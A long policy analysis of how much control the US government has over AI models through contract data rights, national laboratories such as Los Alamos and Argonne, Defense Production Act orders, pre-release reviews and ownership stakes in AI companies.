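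*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes building a model to specification through a tender, in which the government defines the system and companies bid to build it, or through a looser partnership, in which the government and one company design the system together and perhaps share the cost. Either could meet the study's test for a government-led project, but only if officials control when the model is trained and get their own copy, rather than just ordering and paying for it.

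### Rights in the weights

In US defence contracts, the government's rights in what a company develops depend mainly on who paid to develop it. The Department of Defense's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 27*, which contracting officers have had to use since February 2026, sets out four standard licences for things that are not commercial products.

| Who paid | Licence | What the government may do |
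|---|---|---|
| The government alone | Unlimited rights | Use, change or release the material for any purpose, and let others do so |
| Both | Government-purpose rights | Do anything with it inside the government, but share it outside only for government purposes; after a negotiable period, normally five years, the rights become unlimited |
| The company alone, for technical data | Limited rights | Use it inside the government, and release it outside only in a few cases |
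| The company alone, for software | Restricted rights | Run it on one computer at a time, with some copying and modification |

Even unlimited rights don't give the government exclusive control. Under DFARS's *Rights in Other Than Commercial Computer Software* (2025), the licence is non-exclusive, and the company keeps every right it doesn't grant. A company could deliver weights that taxpayers had funded entirely and still sell the same model to others, unless another rule or contract term stopped it. If the contract doesn't list the weights as something the company must deliver, the government could have a broad licence to use them but no copy.

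It isn't clear that weights belong in any of these categories. The DFARS clause defines computer software as programs, source code, formulae and related material that would let someone recreate the software. It excludes databases, which it defines as collections of recorded data that a computer can process, and a file of weights fits that description fairly well too. If privately funded weights are software, the standard licence covers only one computer at a time, which would make a large model almost useless unless the contract allowed more. If they are technical data, the government can use them on any number of computers, but it usually needs the company's permission before an outside firm can use them.

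Either way, an agency that holds privately funded weights may have trouble hiring a different company to run them. Restricted rights let outside contractors use software for certain jobs, such as fixing faults, combining programs or responding to an urgent tactical situation. Answering everyday queries doesn't appear to be one of them. The agency would then need the developer's agreement before another company could answer such queries with the agency's copy. This gives the developer a form of veto that can't be identified just by checking who has the weights.

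Fine-tuning makes the position even less certain. Suppose a company spends $1 billion of its own money on a general model, and the agency pays $10 million to fine-tune it for rare languages. National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Defense Contracting* (2026) warns that the government might claim the fine-tuned weights as something developed under the contract, and finds no clear regulatory answer. Officials are supposed to work out who paid for each part of the software that they can practicably separate. They could do this if the fine-tuning produced a small file separate from the original weights, but not easily if it changed all the weights, because every weight would then reflect both investments.

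GSA's March draft, *Proposed Government AI System Terms and Conditions*, defined a "custom development" to include changes to models that result from training or fine-tuning for the government. Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* concluded that the government would own a model changed in this way. MeriTalk reports that under the final clause, the government owns custom developments made specifically for it and the contractor keeps the underlying model. That division is hard to apply when a single file contains both.

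These questions all concern legal rights, which matter less once an agency has a working copy on its own machines. If the agency went beyond its licence, the company's remedy would usually be money rather than an order to stop. Data rights therefore matter more for who can share a model, or hire someone else to improve it, than for who can run it immediately.

### Changing and ending the work

The changes clause is one of two standard terms that let the government intervene while a contractor is still working. It allows a contracting officer to order certain changes to the specification without the company's consent, provided they stay within the general scope of the contract. The company must carry them out and can claim extra money and time. For our translation model, officials could probably order support for two more languages but not a switch to writing computer viruses. Contracts for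 commercial products normally don't give the government this power, so both sides must agree to any change.

Nobody has settled how scope applies to models. According to the National Law Review article, contracting officers already ask whether retraining or a version update after the award is ordinary maintenance, a change outside the contract or an event that affects data rights. The company can replace the model the government bought with a rather different one if retraining counts as maintenance, but it may need approval first if retraining counts as a change outside the contract. The classification could therefore decide who controls the model's later versions.

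The government can also end most contracts "for convenience", without showing that the company did anything wrong. It pays for the work done and the reasonable costs of stopping, but not the profit the company expected on the rest. Under the standard clause for fixed-price development work, it can also require the company to hand over unfinished work. For a model, that might include the latest saved weights, if the contract required delivery of the finished ones. The company has no matching right to end the contract, and it must normally keep working during a dispute.

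The power to end a contract doesn't necessarily let a government stop a model's development. A company with other investors could continue the training run at its own expense. The government would then have decided only whether to keep paying, so it wouldn't meet the condition of deciding when development stops. To meet that condition, it would need a contract term that forbids the company to continue alone, or it would have to own something the company can't do without, such as the computers or the training data.

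None of these standard terms applies automatically to "other transaction" agreements, which Congress allows the Pentagon and some other agencies to use for research and prototypes. The FAR mostly doesn't govern these agreements, so the two sides negotiate data rights, changes and termination themselves. Anthropic's July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was an other transaction agreement. Such agreements can give the government more control than a standard contract or much less, and outsiders often can't tell which because many of them aren't public.

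### Officials and contractors' staff

When a contractor's staff run a model that the government holds, the company could in principle end up making the government's decisions. Subpart 7.5 of the FAR, headed "Inherently Governmental Functions" in Schwabe's *Part 7* (2025), is meant to prevent this. It bars agencies from contracting out functions so closely tied to the public interest that government employees must perform them. The usual examples include commanding troops, setting an agency's policy and directing intelligence operations.

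At the translation agency, a contractor's engineers could keep the model running and feed it the messages that officials selected, but they could not decide which foreign groups the agency investigates. Many tasks fall between these two. An engineer who decides which of 50,000 messages the model translates first has some influence over what the agency learns, and an engineer who writes the standing rules for an agent has more. If an official approves whatever the engineers propose, the arrangement formally satisfies the rule, but the engineers are still making the decisions.

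The rule also reveals little about who builds the model, because governments routinely contract out research. It requires officials to make certain decisions themselves but does not show that they do, so anyone assessing control still has to find out who actually makes those decisions.

The staff's employment status is even weaker evidence. The FAR generally forbids an agency to supervise a contractor's staff continuously, as if it employed them, unless a statute allows it. Officials set the tasks, and the company manages its staff. An engineer may therefore work only on the agency's model for five years without becoming a government employee. Whether the agency could replace the engineers matters more. If nobody else can operate the system, the company can stop queries by withdrawing its staff, even though the government owns the weights and the machines.

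### ENIAC and the Manhattan Project

Historical data on government-controlled technology depend on similar judgements about who employed whom. The study that tested 27.5 innovations for US government control found 7.71 controlled cases. Government staff completed 6.04 of these, and contractors completed the other 1.67, or 22%.

The study counts people as government employees if they worked primarily for the government, whoever paid their wages. It therefore treats the workers of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, as government staff. But it treats the builders of ENIAC, an early electronic computer, as academics under contract. They worked at the University of Pennsylvania, and the US Army paid for the machine.

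Both labels are debatable. The University of California ran the Los Alamos laboratory under contract, and the chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford. Much of the Manhattan Project would count as contractors' work if we went by formal employment. ENIAC's designers spent the war years building a machine that the army had ordered for calculating artillery tables, so they were arguably working primarily for the government.

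Recoding either the electronic computer or the bomb changes the result noticeably. The study counts the electronic computer as a third of a case because several groups developed it. The calculation below assumes that this third represents ENIAC and that the bomb is one full case.

| Coding | Cases completed by contractors | Share of 7.71 |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 1.67 | 22% |
| Manhattan Project as contractors | 2.67 | 35% |
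| ENIAC's builders as government staff | 1.34 | 17% |
| Both changes | 2.34 | 30% |

A single full case changes the share by 13 percentage points, so the 22% is a weak basis for forecasting AI. The study describes these labels as quick and exploratory. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, which uses a different set of innovations, finds that consortia and private contracts were the most common forms of government-led project. This also suggests that contractors were not rare.

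The recodings change only who is recorded as having finished the work, so the number of innovations under government control stays at 7.71. According to the study, this matters because when government staff complete an innovation, no one else can immediately produce it, which makes the government's control more exclusive. ENIAC supports this reasoning, because the army got its computer but the two leading designers left the university in 1946 and founded a company to build computers commercially. An AI developer that trains a model for the government would likewise still know how to train another, even if it kept no copy of the weights.

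The government can also limit what contractors do with the knowledge they gain, as it did in the Manhattan Project. The contractors learned a great deal about making bombs, but secrecy rules and government ownership of the plants and material kept them from making any for themselves. Whether the scientists were formally government employees made little difference to who controlled the bomb.

### Signing under threat

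*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* separates contractors, whose work is supposed to be voluntary, from companies that the government compels. It counts a project as legal compulsion only if the government uses a legal instrument, such as Title I of the Defense Production Act, to make a company accept the work. A project still counts as a contract if officials merely press the company until it signs, or if the company signs willingly and the government later orders it to put that contract ahead of its other work.

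Suppose the government demands that two developers each train a model for it, stop when told to, and deliver the weights. Officials threaten both with an order under the Act. One signs an agreement before the order is issued, while the other refuses, receives the order and complies. The government ends up with the same powers over both models, but the study's rule classifies the first company as a voluntary contractor and the second as a compelled one. A signed agreement would also count as voluntary if officials had instead threatened, as in the Anthropic dispute, to withdraw other business or label the company a security risk.

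The rule is practical because it is much easier to establish whether the government issued an order than how frightened a company's directors were. Moving a case between contracts (9%) and compulsion (3%) does not change the study's main forecast, because both count towards the 34% for a government-led project.

One reason the workshop recorded for expecting voluntary contracts was that companies might fear more coercive measures later if they declined. The 9% therefore includes cases where companies sign under that pressure, and isn't the probability of a willing partnership. This distinction matters more in the prediction market on managerial authority over OpenAI, where the company's own decision to work with the government doesn't count. A dispute there could be entirely about whether a contract signed under pressure was the company's own decision.

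A short history of an arrangement is more useful than either label for describing it. The history would cover what officials threatened and when, whether the company gave the government terms that it had refused to other large customers, and whether the company can decline to renew. The last is probably the most informative, because a company that signed under pressure in March but can safely leave in two years is in a different position from one that expects the same threat at every renewal.

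### Counting contractors or leaving them out

If all contractors' work counted as government control, much of the defence industry would already be nationalised. The US government specifies Lockheed Martin's fighter jets, pays for their development and can cancel the programme, yet Lockheed has its own shareholders and management and is generally considered a private company. The same rule would also cover an AI company that sold one chatbot to one ministry.

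One of the Manifold markets on nationalisation leaves contractors out, which avoids this problem but misses an important case. Suppose our translation company trains its model on government computers, starts and stops when officials tell it to, delivers the weights and deletes its own copy. Officials then choose every query. The company remains private and might have a dozen other products. Under a rule that ignores contractors, this would not count as government control, although the government controls the model about as completely as anyone can control one.

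Asking whether the government controls the model, rather than the company, removes most of the difficulty. The government can control the translation model without running the company that built it, just as Lockheed's jets can be government projects without Lockheed being a government body. The contract terms that are useful as evidence are those that let officials act even if the company objects. A right to order training to stop, a delivered copy of the model and freedom to choose its uses would be strong evidence of government control. A large payment, a long relationship or the presence of the company's engineers in a government building would be weak evidence.

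A company that works for the government on every model it trains, one contract after another, may eventually have no independent decisions left to make. Assessing each model separately would show that the government controlled every model, but not that it had effectively taken over the company.

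## Does operation by a national laboratory make a model the government's?

In 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory installed one of OpenAI's models on a supercomputer that the US government owns and a private contractor's employees run. Other national laboratories train their own models, and some public institutions publish their models' weights for anyone to use. The government's control differs a great deal between these cases, even where the same department owns the site.

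### Who runs a national laboratory

The US Department of Energy has 17 national laboratories, and its own employees run only one, the National Energy Technology Laboratory. The other 16 are government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) sites. The department owns the land, the buildings and most of the equipment, while a management-and-operating contractor runs the site and employs the staff. This contractor is often a company that universities and firms set up for the purpose. At Los Alamos, the contractor is Triad National Security, which belongs to the University of California, the Texas A&M University System and Battelle, a non-profit research organisation.

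The department pays for most of the work and decides what it should achieve. Federal civil servants at the site monitor safety, security and spending. The department also grades the contractor every year and reduces its fee if the grade is poor. The contractor decides how to do the work, and Congress lets the laboratories spend a few per cent of their budgets on research that their staff propose.

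The department has supervised its laboratories more closely at some times than at others. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* cites experts who thought that the best sponsors set only "the what" and leave "the how" to the laboratory. It adds that the department later tightened its oversight and drew complaints about micromanagement. The government could still control a model under either style, at least by the test for a US-government-led project, which doesn't require officials to make the technical choices.

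The government can also replace the operator. Los Alamos changed operators in 2006 and 2018, and most of the staff kept their jobs while the machines and data stayed in place. An operator that lost its contract could not take a model with it, whereas a company that serves a model from its own data centre could keep the model.

The navy owns and runs the Naval Research Laboratory in Washington. A naval officer commands it and its scientists are mostly federal employees, so an official there can give a researcher a direct order. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California is government-owned but contractor-operated (GOCO), so an official would normally give the instruction to the contractor, which would pass it on.

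*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* counts both the Naval Research Laboratory and Livermore as government laboratories. A laboratory qualifies if a government agency owns most of it, or if government officials make up most of its management or board. The Naval Research Laboratory meets both conditions, while Livermore meets only the ownership condition.

This rule sensibly ignores who employs the staff, but it has some odd results. An AI company would become a government laboratory if an agency bought 51% of it, even if officials took no part in running it. The study's forecast of military control has a similar oddity. It treats the Department of Energy as civilian, so a project that the nuclear weapons laboratories ran for the department would count as civilian.

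The rule also applies only to a project's form, so a model at Livermore counts as government-led only if its project meets the study's two conditions.

### Los Alamos in wartime

The University of California began operating Los Alamos in 1943 under a contract with the US Army. The university hired and paid the staff and bought supplies. The army built and guarded the site, and at first did not tell the university's business officers what the laboratory was for. Robert Oppenheimer, a professor at the university, directed the research and reported to General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project.

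Groves originally wanted the scientists to join the army as officers, but some of the people Oppenheimer was trying to recruit objected, and the scientists remained civilians. Their civilian status mattered a good deal to them and probably to the quality of their work, but the army still took the finished weapons, and the university had no say over their use.

Los Alamos's use of IBM punch-card machines is a closer parallel to what laboratories now do with AI companies. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* recounts that in the autumn of 1943, physicists there tested the machines against a team of people with desk calculators. The machines pulled ahead after a couple of days because they didn't tire, and the laboratory adopted them. It then decided what those machines calculated, but nobody would say that the army had taken control of IBM, or of the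 same kind of machine in other offices.

### Hosting a company's model

OpenAI signed an agreement with the national laboratories in January 2025. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), the company would work with Microsoft to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. Researchers from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, the three laboratories that design and maintain US nuclear weapons, would share the model.

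That May, according to Vox, an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of the o3 model. Venado is not connected to the internet, and scientists use the model from their desktop computers much as other people use ChatGPT. In August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that o3 was running on Venado on a classified network. The laboratory said the model's uses include work on the ageing of plutonium and defences against biological threats.

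The laboratory therefore has a working copy of the weights on a government machine, and OpenAI has its own. The agreement could still forbid the laboratory to retrain its copy or transfer it to another computer, and OpenAI could have encrypted the files so that they run only on Venado. We can't tell from the public accounts whether either is the case.

It is clearer who chooses the users. Vox reports that Venado's move to the classified network ended a number of scientific projects that had been using it. Los Alamos National Laboratory says the plan had always been to move the machine to a secure network for national security work. The users changed because the computer's owner had a new purpose for it, and OpenAI continued to serve everyone else from its own machines.

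OpenAI did place a limit on work in nuclear security. It promised "careful and selective review of use cases", and consultation on safety from its researchers with security clearances. OpenAI may be able to refuse a proposed use, or its staff may only give advice. If it can refuse, it has a formal veto over some classes of query. On a closed network, the company could not see a query or shut the model down from outside, so the veto would be difficult to enforce unless OpenAI's own staff took part in the work. The model might still refuse some requests because of its training.

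On the test of who can run, stop, see and change queries, this arrangement probably gives the government close to full control of one copy. That is more control than OpenAI later offered the Department of War, which under the February 2026 agreement could use the company's models only through a cloud with OpenAI's safety software in place. The difference comes from the terms of supply, since both customers are parts of the US government but only the laboratory, which is staffed by a contractor, received the weights.

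The government had no part in the decisions when OpenAI trained o3, so Los Alamos's operation of the model does not make it a government-led project. The result could have been different if OpenAI had handed over a half-trained model. Under the definition of nationalisation in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, a transfer of the unfinished weights alone can be enough. If Los Alamos had then completed the training under the government's authority, the case would seem to qualify, even if OpenAI had been willing and had kept a copy.

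Los Alamos is getting more computers, but these won't give it newer models. In July the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the three weapons laboratories, announced plans for two more machines there, Mission and Vision (NNSA 2026). Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build both with Nvidia's chips, one for weapons research and the other for less sensitive science. By late 2026 OpenAI had released much stronger models than o3, but the laboratory could get one only if the company agreed to supply it. Aric Hagberg, who leads the laboratory's computational sciences division, told Vox that "we find ourselves not in a leadership role here".

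### Training a model at a laboratory

Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, has been training its own models in a project called AuroraGPT. Argonne is another GOCO site, operated by a company owned by the University of Chicago. It trains the models on scientific papers and data as well as ordinary text, using Aurora, a supercomputer with more than 60,000 graphics chips. Its early models had about 7 billion parameters, a small fraction of the 2.8 trillion in Kimi K3.

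The government's position is much stronger here than with o3. It owns the machine, funds the laboratory and can obtain the weights, so the Department of Energy could stop a training run by withdrawing the computer. The researchers on the contractor's payroll choose the data and settings, but those are decisions about how the work is done. The scientists may have proposed the project and officials merely let it happen, but I think that matters less for control than for describing who had the idea, since the department could have said no at any point and the researchers had nowhere comparable to go.

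A project at the three weapons laboratories is an even clearer case. According to Sandia Lab News, Sandia, Los Alamos and Livermore built a prototype model by federated learning, which trains one model on data kept in several places. Usually, each site trains a copy on its own data and sends back only the changes to the weights, which are then combined. NNSA paid for the work. Si Hammond, one of its programme directors, said the agency would need a lasting ability to train and retrain models on its classified data. A company could not easily do this alone, because it would need the government's permission to see the data.

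Using a laboratory's computer is much weaker evidence of government control. The Department of Energy lets companies pay to do confidential work on its supercomputers, and outside scientists can compete for time on them. If a university group wins time on Aurora and trains a model there, the government supplies the computer and can end the allocation, but the group decides what to train and will normally take the weights when it leaves.

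The Genesis Mission combines nearly all these arrangements. President Trump created it by executive order in November 2025 and put the Department of Energy in charge of using AI to speed up science. The department's *Genesis Mission Models Team* describes leading reasoning models tuned for the department and for NNSA, models for particular sciences, and AI agents built on US companies' models. The laboratories might control every part of a small model that predicts how a material behaves, but they would have only nominal control over an agent that sends each query to a company's cloud. Their control over a tuned model would depend on whether they receive the weights or the company keeps them on its own cloud.

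Companies also supply a good part of the mission's resources. Around 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and industry has promised $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and similar help, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. As of late November 2026, Congress had not passed the mission's budget for the new financial year, and both chambers had rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. If public money falls short, the laboratories will presumably depend more on what companies choose to provide.

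Government direction is easiest to see in the weapons work. In September, NNSA's administrator wrote in War on the Rocks' *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* that the mission's platform would help improve warhead designs and speed up production. The agency sets those aims, and the contractors who run the laboratories may not use its classified data to pursue others. In much of the civilian work, teams from laboratories, universities and companies propose projects and apply for money. MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* counts more than 5,000 proposals and 297 projects. The teams typically own their inventions, and the government gets rights to use them.

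### Publishing the weights

In August the Department of Energy (2026) launched a programme to produce open-weight models for science. FedScoop reported that Arcee, a US company, was developing the first, Genesis-Science-1, with the department's scientists. Darío Gil, who directs the Genesis Mission, described the model as "answerable to the scientists" whose work it learns from. That may be true while they are building it, since they can reject a version or ask for another. Once the weights are published, a chemical company in another country could retrain its copy and use it for any purpose without telling them.

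Switzerland has already published such a model. EPFL and ETH Zurich, both federal universities, released Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained it on a public supercomputer and published the weights, the training recipe and details of the data.

Whether the Swiss government controlled the training is debatable. It funds both universities and sets broad objectives for them, but Swiss law gives them considerable independence in research. If the universities' decisions count as the government's, Apertus would pass a Swiss version of the test for a government-led project, because a public body decided on the training and can deploy the finished model as it sees fit.

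Nobody can decide which queries every copy of Apertus answers. Swisscom, a telecommunications company that offers the model to businesses, can turn away a customer, but that customer can download the weights and run them elsewhere. Apertus's developers offer an output filter that removes personal data and advise users to download a new version of the filter every six months, but they can't make anyone install it.

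A rule that treated governments as controlling any model they made would therefore rank Apertus above o3 on Venado. That ranking is right for control over training but misleading for control over use, because the Swiss government has no special power over a foreign company's copy of Apertus.

### Proposals for new institutions

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a National AI Laboratory under the Department of Commerce. It would be a federally funded research and development centre, an institution that a private body runs long-term for a government sponsor. Commerce would choose the operator. Such centres can pay more than the civil service, where the pay cap is, according to the proposal, about half of what some new PhDs earn at AI companies.

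The proposed laboratory would mainly test models, develop standards for measuring them and advise on export controls. The full version might resemble the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, with about 700 staff and $130 million a year. Creating one model of industrial size can cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the proposal, so the laboratory would work largely with models that others had trained. It could therefore be called a national laboratory without controlling any of the leading models.

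The laboratory might not count as a government laboratory under the rule that includes Livermore. Some federally funded centres use the operator's own buildings rather than government sites. If Commerce hired a university that housed the laboratory on its campus, an agency might own little of it and officials might not sit on its board.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers a much larger arrangement, a single project to build AGI under the US government's direct control. Congress would give a board of technical experts binding authority over key decisions, such as whether to train a new model or give an existing one more permissions. Technical staff could also trigger an emergency pause. The design would work with either federal or contractor staff, because the board's power to stop a training run would depend on its binding authority and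 not on who employed the staff.

A proposal can invoke the Manhattan Project without calling for a government laboratory. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI. It mainly suggested giving the executive branch money and the authority to sign long contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The companies would then operate the models, and the government's control would depend on those contracts.

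### Which facts about a laboratory matter

The most useful facts are who has the weights, who directs the training, and who can admit or exclude users.

| Model | Who has the weights | Who directs the training | Who decides on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 on Venado | The laboratory has one copy; OpenAI has its own | OpenAI | The laboratory and NNSA for their copy, perhaps with a veto for OpenAI over some uses |
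| The weapons laboratories' federated model | The laboratories | NNSA, through the laboratories | NNSA and the laboratories |
| Genesis-Science-1, once published | Anyone | The Department of Energy and Arcee, in unclear proportions | Each holder, for its own copy |
| Apertus | Anyone | Swiss public institutions | Each holder, for its own copy |

Which facts matter most depends on the question. Whether officials could use a model next week against a company's wishes depends mostly on who holds the weights and who uses the model, so the government is in a strong position with o3 on Venado. Whether the government could stop the development of a dangerous model depends on its authority over training, and its copy of o3 hardly matters here. Only the federated model, which is a prototype, gives the government a strong position on both questions.

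Ownership of the site where a model runs is weak evidence by itself of who controls the model. In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its sites, including Idaho National Laboratory, for private companies to build AI data centres. A company that trains a model there on its own chips, with its own money, is mainly a tenant. If Los Alamos instead rented space in a commercial data centre and kept the only keys to a model there, that model would be about as much the government's as the one on Venado, even though a company owned the building.

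The operator matters more if it has its own interest in the model. A university that runs a laboratory for a fee has little reason to resist an instruction to stop training. An AI company running the same laboratory might be training a rival model elsewhere, with staff who move between the two. The department would still own the site and could replace the company, but it might not find anyone else who could finish the model.

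## Do emergency powers, reviews and ownership stakes amount to control?

A government can influence a model that it does not build, host or hold. It may have emergency powers over the developer, a chance to examine the model before release, or shares in the company. In 2026 the US government used or considered all three with AI developers. They affect different decisions, and most would not be enough alone to give officials control of a model.

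### Contracts a company can't refuse

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the emergency law that Hegseth mentioned in his threat to Anthropic. Title I lets the president require companies to accept federal contracts for materials and services and prioritize them over other customers' orders, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). During the COVID-19 pandemic, the first Trump administration used the Act to have General Motors produce ventilators.

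The simplest order officials could give an AI company would be to run the government's queries first when chips are scarce, which would make everyone else wait longer. A very large number of government queries could also leave the company with too few chips to train its next model, even though officials had made no decision about training.

The original Act also let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The president could use today's Act to make a company sell access to a model, but not to seize the company or the model's weights.

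The remaining limits are fairly loose. The Congressional Research Service says the president must find that a material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that defence needs can't otherwise be met without seriously disrupting the civilian market. The Act's wording ties these findings to orders that control the general distribution of a material, so an order to one company for one service may not need them. The term "national defence" can also be read broadly. Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act*, a critique for the libertarian Cato Institute, that administrations of both parties have stretched the term until the Act became a general tool for intervening in the economy.

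Officials have already used the Defense Production Act on AI developers, but only to get information, not to make decisions about their models. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) described the Biden administration's reporting requirement in January 2024. The requirement relied on a power in Title VII to collect information from industry, and President Trump revoked the underlying executive order a year later.

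### Changing the terms or the model

It is much less clear whether Title I could change what a model does or what its supplier forbids. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, a company must accept a priority order and can't give it worse terms than comparable orders. But the company may refuse if the buyer won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale", or if the order is for something it doesn't supply. Three possible orders to an AI company conflict with these rules to different degrees.

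- An order to supply the existing model on the company's usual terms looks well within the Act. The government would get access, and the company would keep its prohibitions.
- An order to supply the same model without the prohibitions is open to dispute. The company could call its usage policy an established term of sale. Officials could answer that terms of sale means things like price and delivery, and that a company which had already relaxed its policy for government customers could hardly call it fixed.
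- An order to retrain the model so that it stops refusing certain requests has the weakest basis, because a retrained model is arguably a product that the company doesn't supply.

The government's best argument for the second and third orders would come from another part of Title I, which lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. A broad reading of that phrase could cover almost any instruction. No court has ruled on whether it covers an AI model's terms or training. If a court upheld an order to retrain a model or deliver its weights, Title I would give the government positive control over at least one copy.

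Title I also expires unless Congress keeps renewing it. Most of the Act lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, and again in October and November 2025. The stopgap law that Trump signed in early September moved the next expiry from 30 September to 11 December 2026, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's draft, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) predicted that Congress would deal with the 11 December deadlines through a large year-end package, another short extension or both. A finding that the government has unused control through Title I may therefore change from one month to the next. Export-control law, which the government used to restrict Anthropic's models in June, has no such expiry date.

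A House bill would extend the Act to 2031 but limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A House committee approved it by 41 votes to none in April. The limit would matter to whether Title I counts as control, because the national accounts disregard powers that exist only in exceptional circumstances. At present, the use of Title I depends mainly on what the president thinks necessary, so it is harder to disregard as an exceptional power.

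### Reviews before release

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order directing officials to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners.

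Press accounts described this as a review up to 30 days before release. In the order, the 30 days are counted back from the release to trusted partners, who would themselves get the model early, so officials could see it well before the public does. But they could not stop the release, because the order makes the scheme voluntary and states that nothing in that section authorises compulsory licensing or permits for new models.

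Companies had considerable influence over the order. Trump had planned to sign a version with a 90-day window on 21 May. Buntz (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* that he cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand, after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks told him the wait would slow American laboratories in their competition with China.

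Trump signed a second directive on 5 June. According to Buntz, it sets up a framework for getting the most advanced AI to soldiers and intelligence staff while ensuring its responsible use. This concerns the government's own use of AI. Officials could run more queries as a result, but that purpose doesn't give them a say over a company's other customers.

A week later, the government did restrict access by order, in an export-control letter of 12 June that barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern, and officials had described only one narrow way around Fable's safeguards, and only orally. The company said that other public models could find the same software flaws without such a workaround. Anthropic complied but disagreed with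 the order. It also said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a process set out in law by Congress.

CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order the general shutdown that followed. The government thus caused the whole suspension but ordered only part of it. Recording the whole shutdown as a government order would therefore be inaccurate, but a record of the directive's terms alone would understate its effect.

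The two June measures also show that a disclaimer in one document can leave the government's other legal powers intact. The executive order ruled out using its own section to create a licence requirement, but ten days later the Commerce Department imposed one under a different power. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called this an escalation in the use of export controls on leading models.

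On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. The Associated Press described it as a promise by the companies to "self-police". The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so although the companies agreed to be checked, officials gained no veto.

A power to halt a release would turn any of these reviews into control. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, called in November for the government to have that power over catastrophically risky models. They also report that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act, a bill on advanced AI, to add audits and disclosure about AI systems that help build their successors. Audits would give officials more information, but only the power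 to halt would let them decide whether a model is released, and even that would be only negative control.

### Shares, seats and vetoes

A share in a company can carry several rights, and governments have often taken some without the others. Dividends give a government money, votes help it choose the directors, a board seat gives it a voice in the company's decisions, and a special veto lets it block specified decisions. Three existing stakes combine these rights in different ways.

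| Stake | Votes | Board | Vetoes | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government in Intel, 2025 | About 10%, which it agreed to cast with the board on most matters | No seat | None | Dividends, if Intel pays any |
| US government in US Steel, 2025 | No ordinary votes | One director | A list of named decisions | None |
| State-backed fund in ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary, 2021 | 1% | One of three directors | Not fully public | 1% |

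The Intel stake cost about $8.9 billion, most of which the government had already promised the chipmaker as grants. The stake gives the government a large financial interest but very little formal say. The government has much more formal say in US Steel, though little financial interest. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company, the US government received a single "golden share", which lets the president or his nominee block decisions such as moving the headquarters from Pittsburgh, sending production abroad or closing certain plants.

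Soon after the government acquired its golden share in US Steel, the commerce secretary reportedly told the company's chief executive that the government would invoke it to block a plan to stop processing steel at the plant in Granite City, Illinois. US Steel dropped the plan in September 2025, apparently because of the threat.

The Chinese state holds a share in a subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns the video app Douyin. China calls such holdings "special management shares", and they are usually about 1% of a company or one of its units. The state's representative is one of three directors on the subsidiary's board, so the other two could outvote them. But the state also licenses the company's services and can punish its managers. Much of the representative's influence probably comes from those powers, and a pension fund with the same seat would have far less influence.

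A golden share in an AI company could let the government veto the decisions that matter for models: releasing a new one, sending weights abroad, or training above a certain size. A veto over all three would give the government a great deal of negative control without any claim on profits, whereas a stake on the Intel terms would let it share in profits with almost no control.

The American proposals of 2026 gave less detail about the government's rights as a shareholder than about money. Buntz cites a report from the news site NOTUS that senior officials had held preliminary talks with AI companies about buying shares. Trump said his team would "look into" giving the public a stake, which he called a partnership. Kalash mentions reports that OpenAI had discussed a government stake of 5%. None of these reports describes voting rights, and the other shareholders could ignore a government that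 held 5% without special rights.

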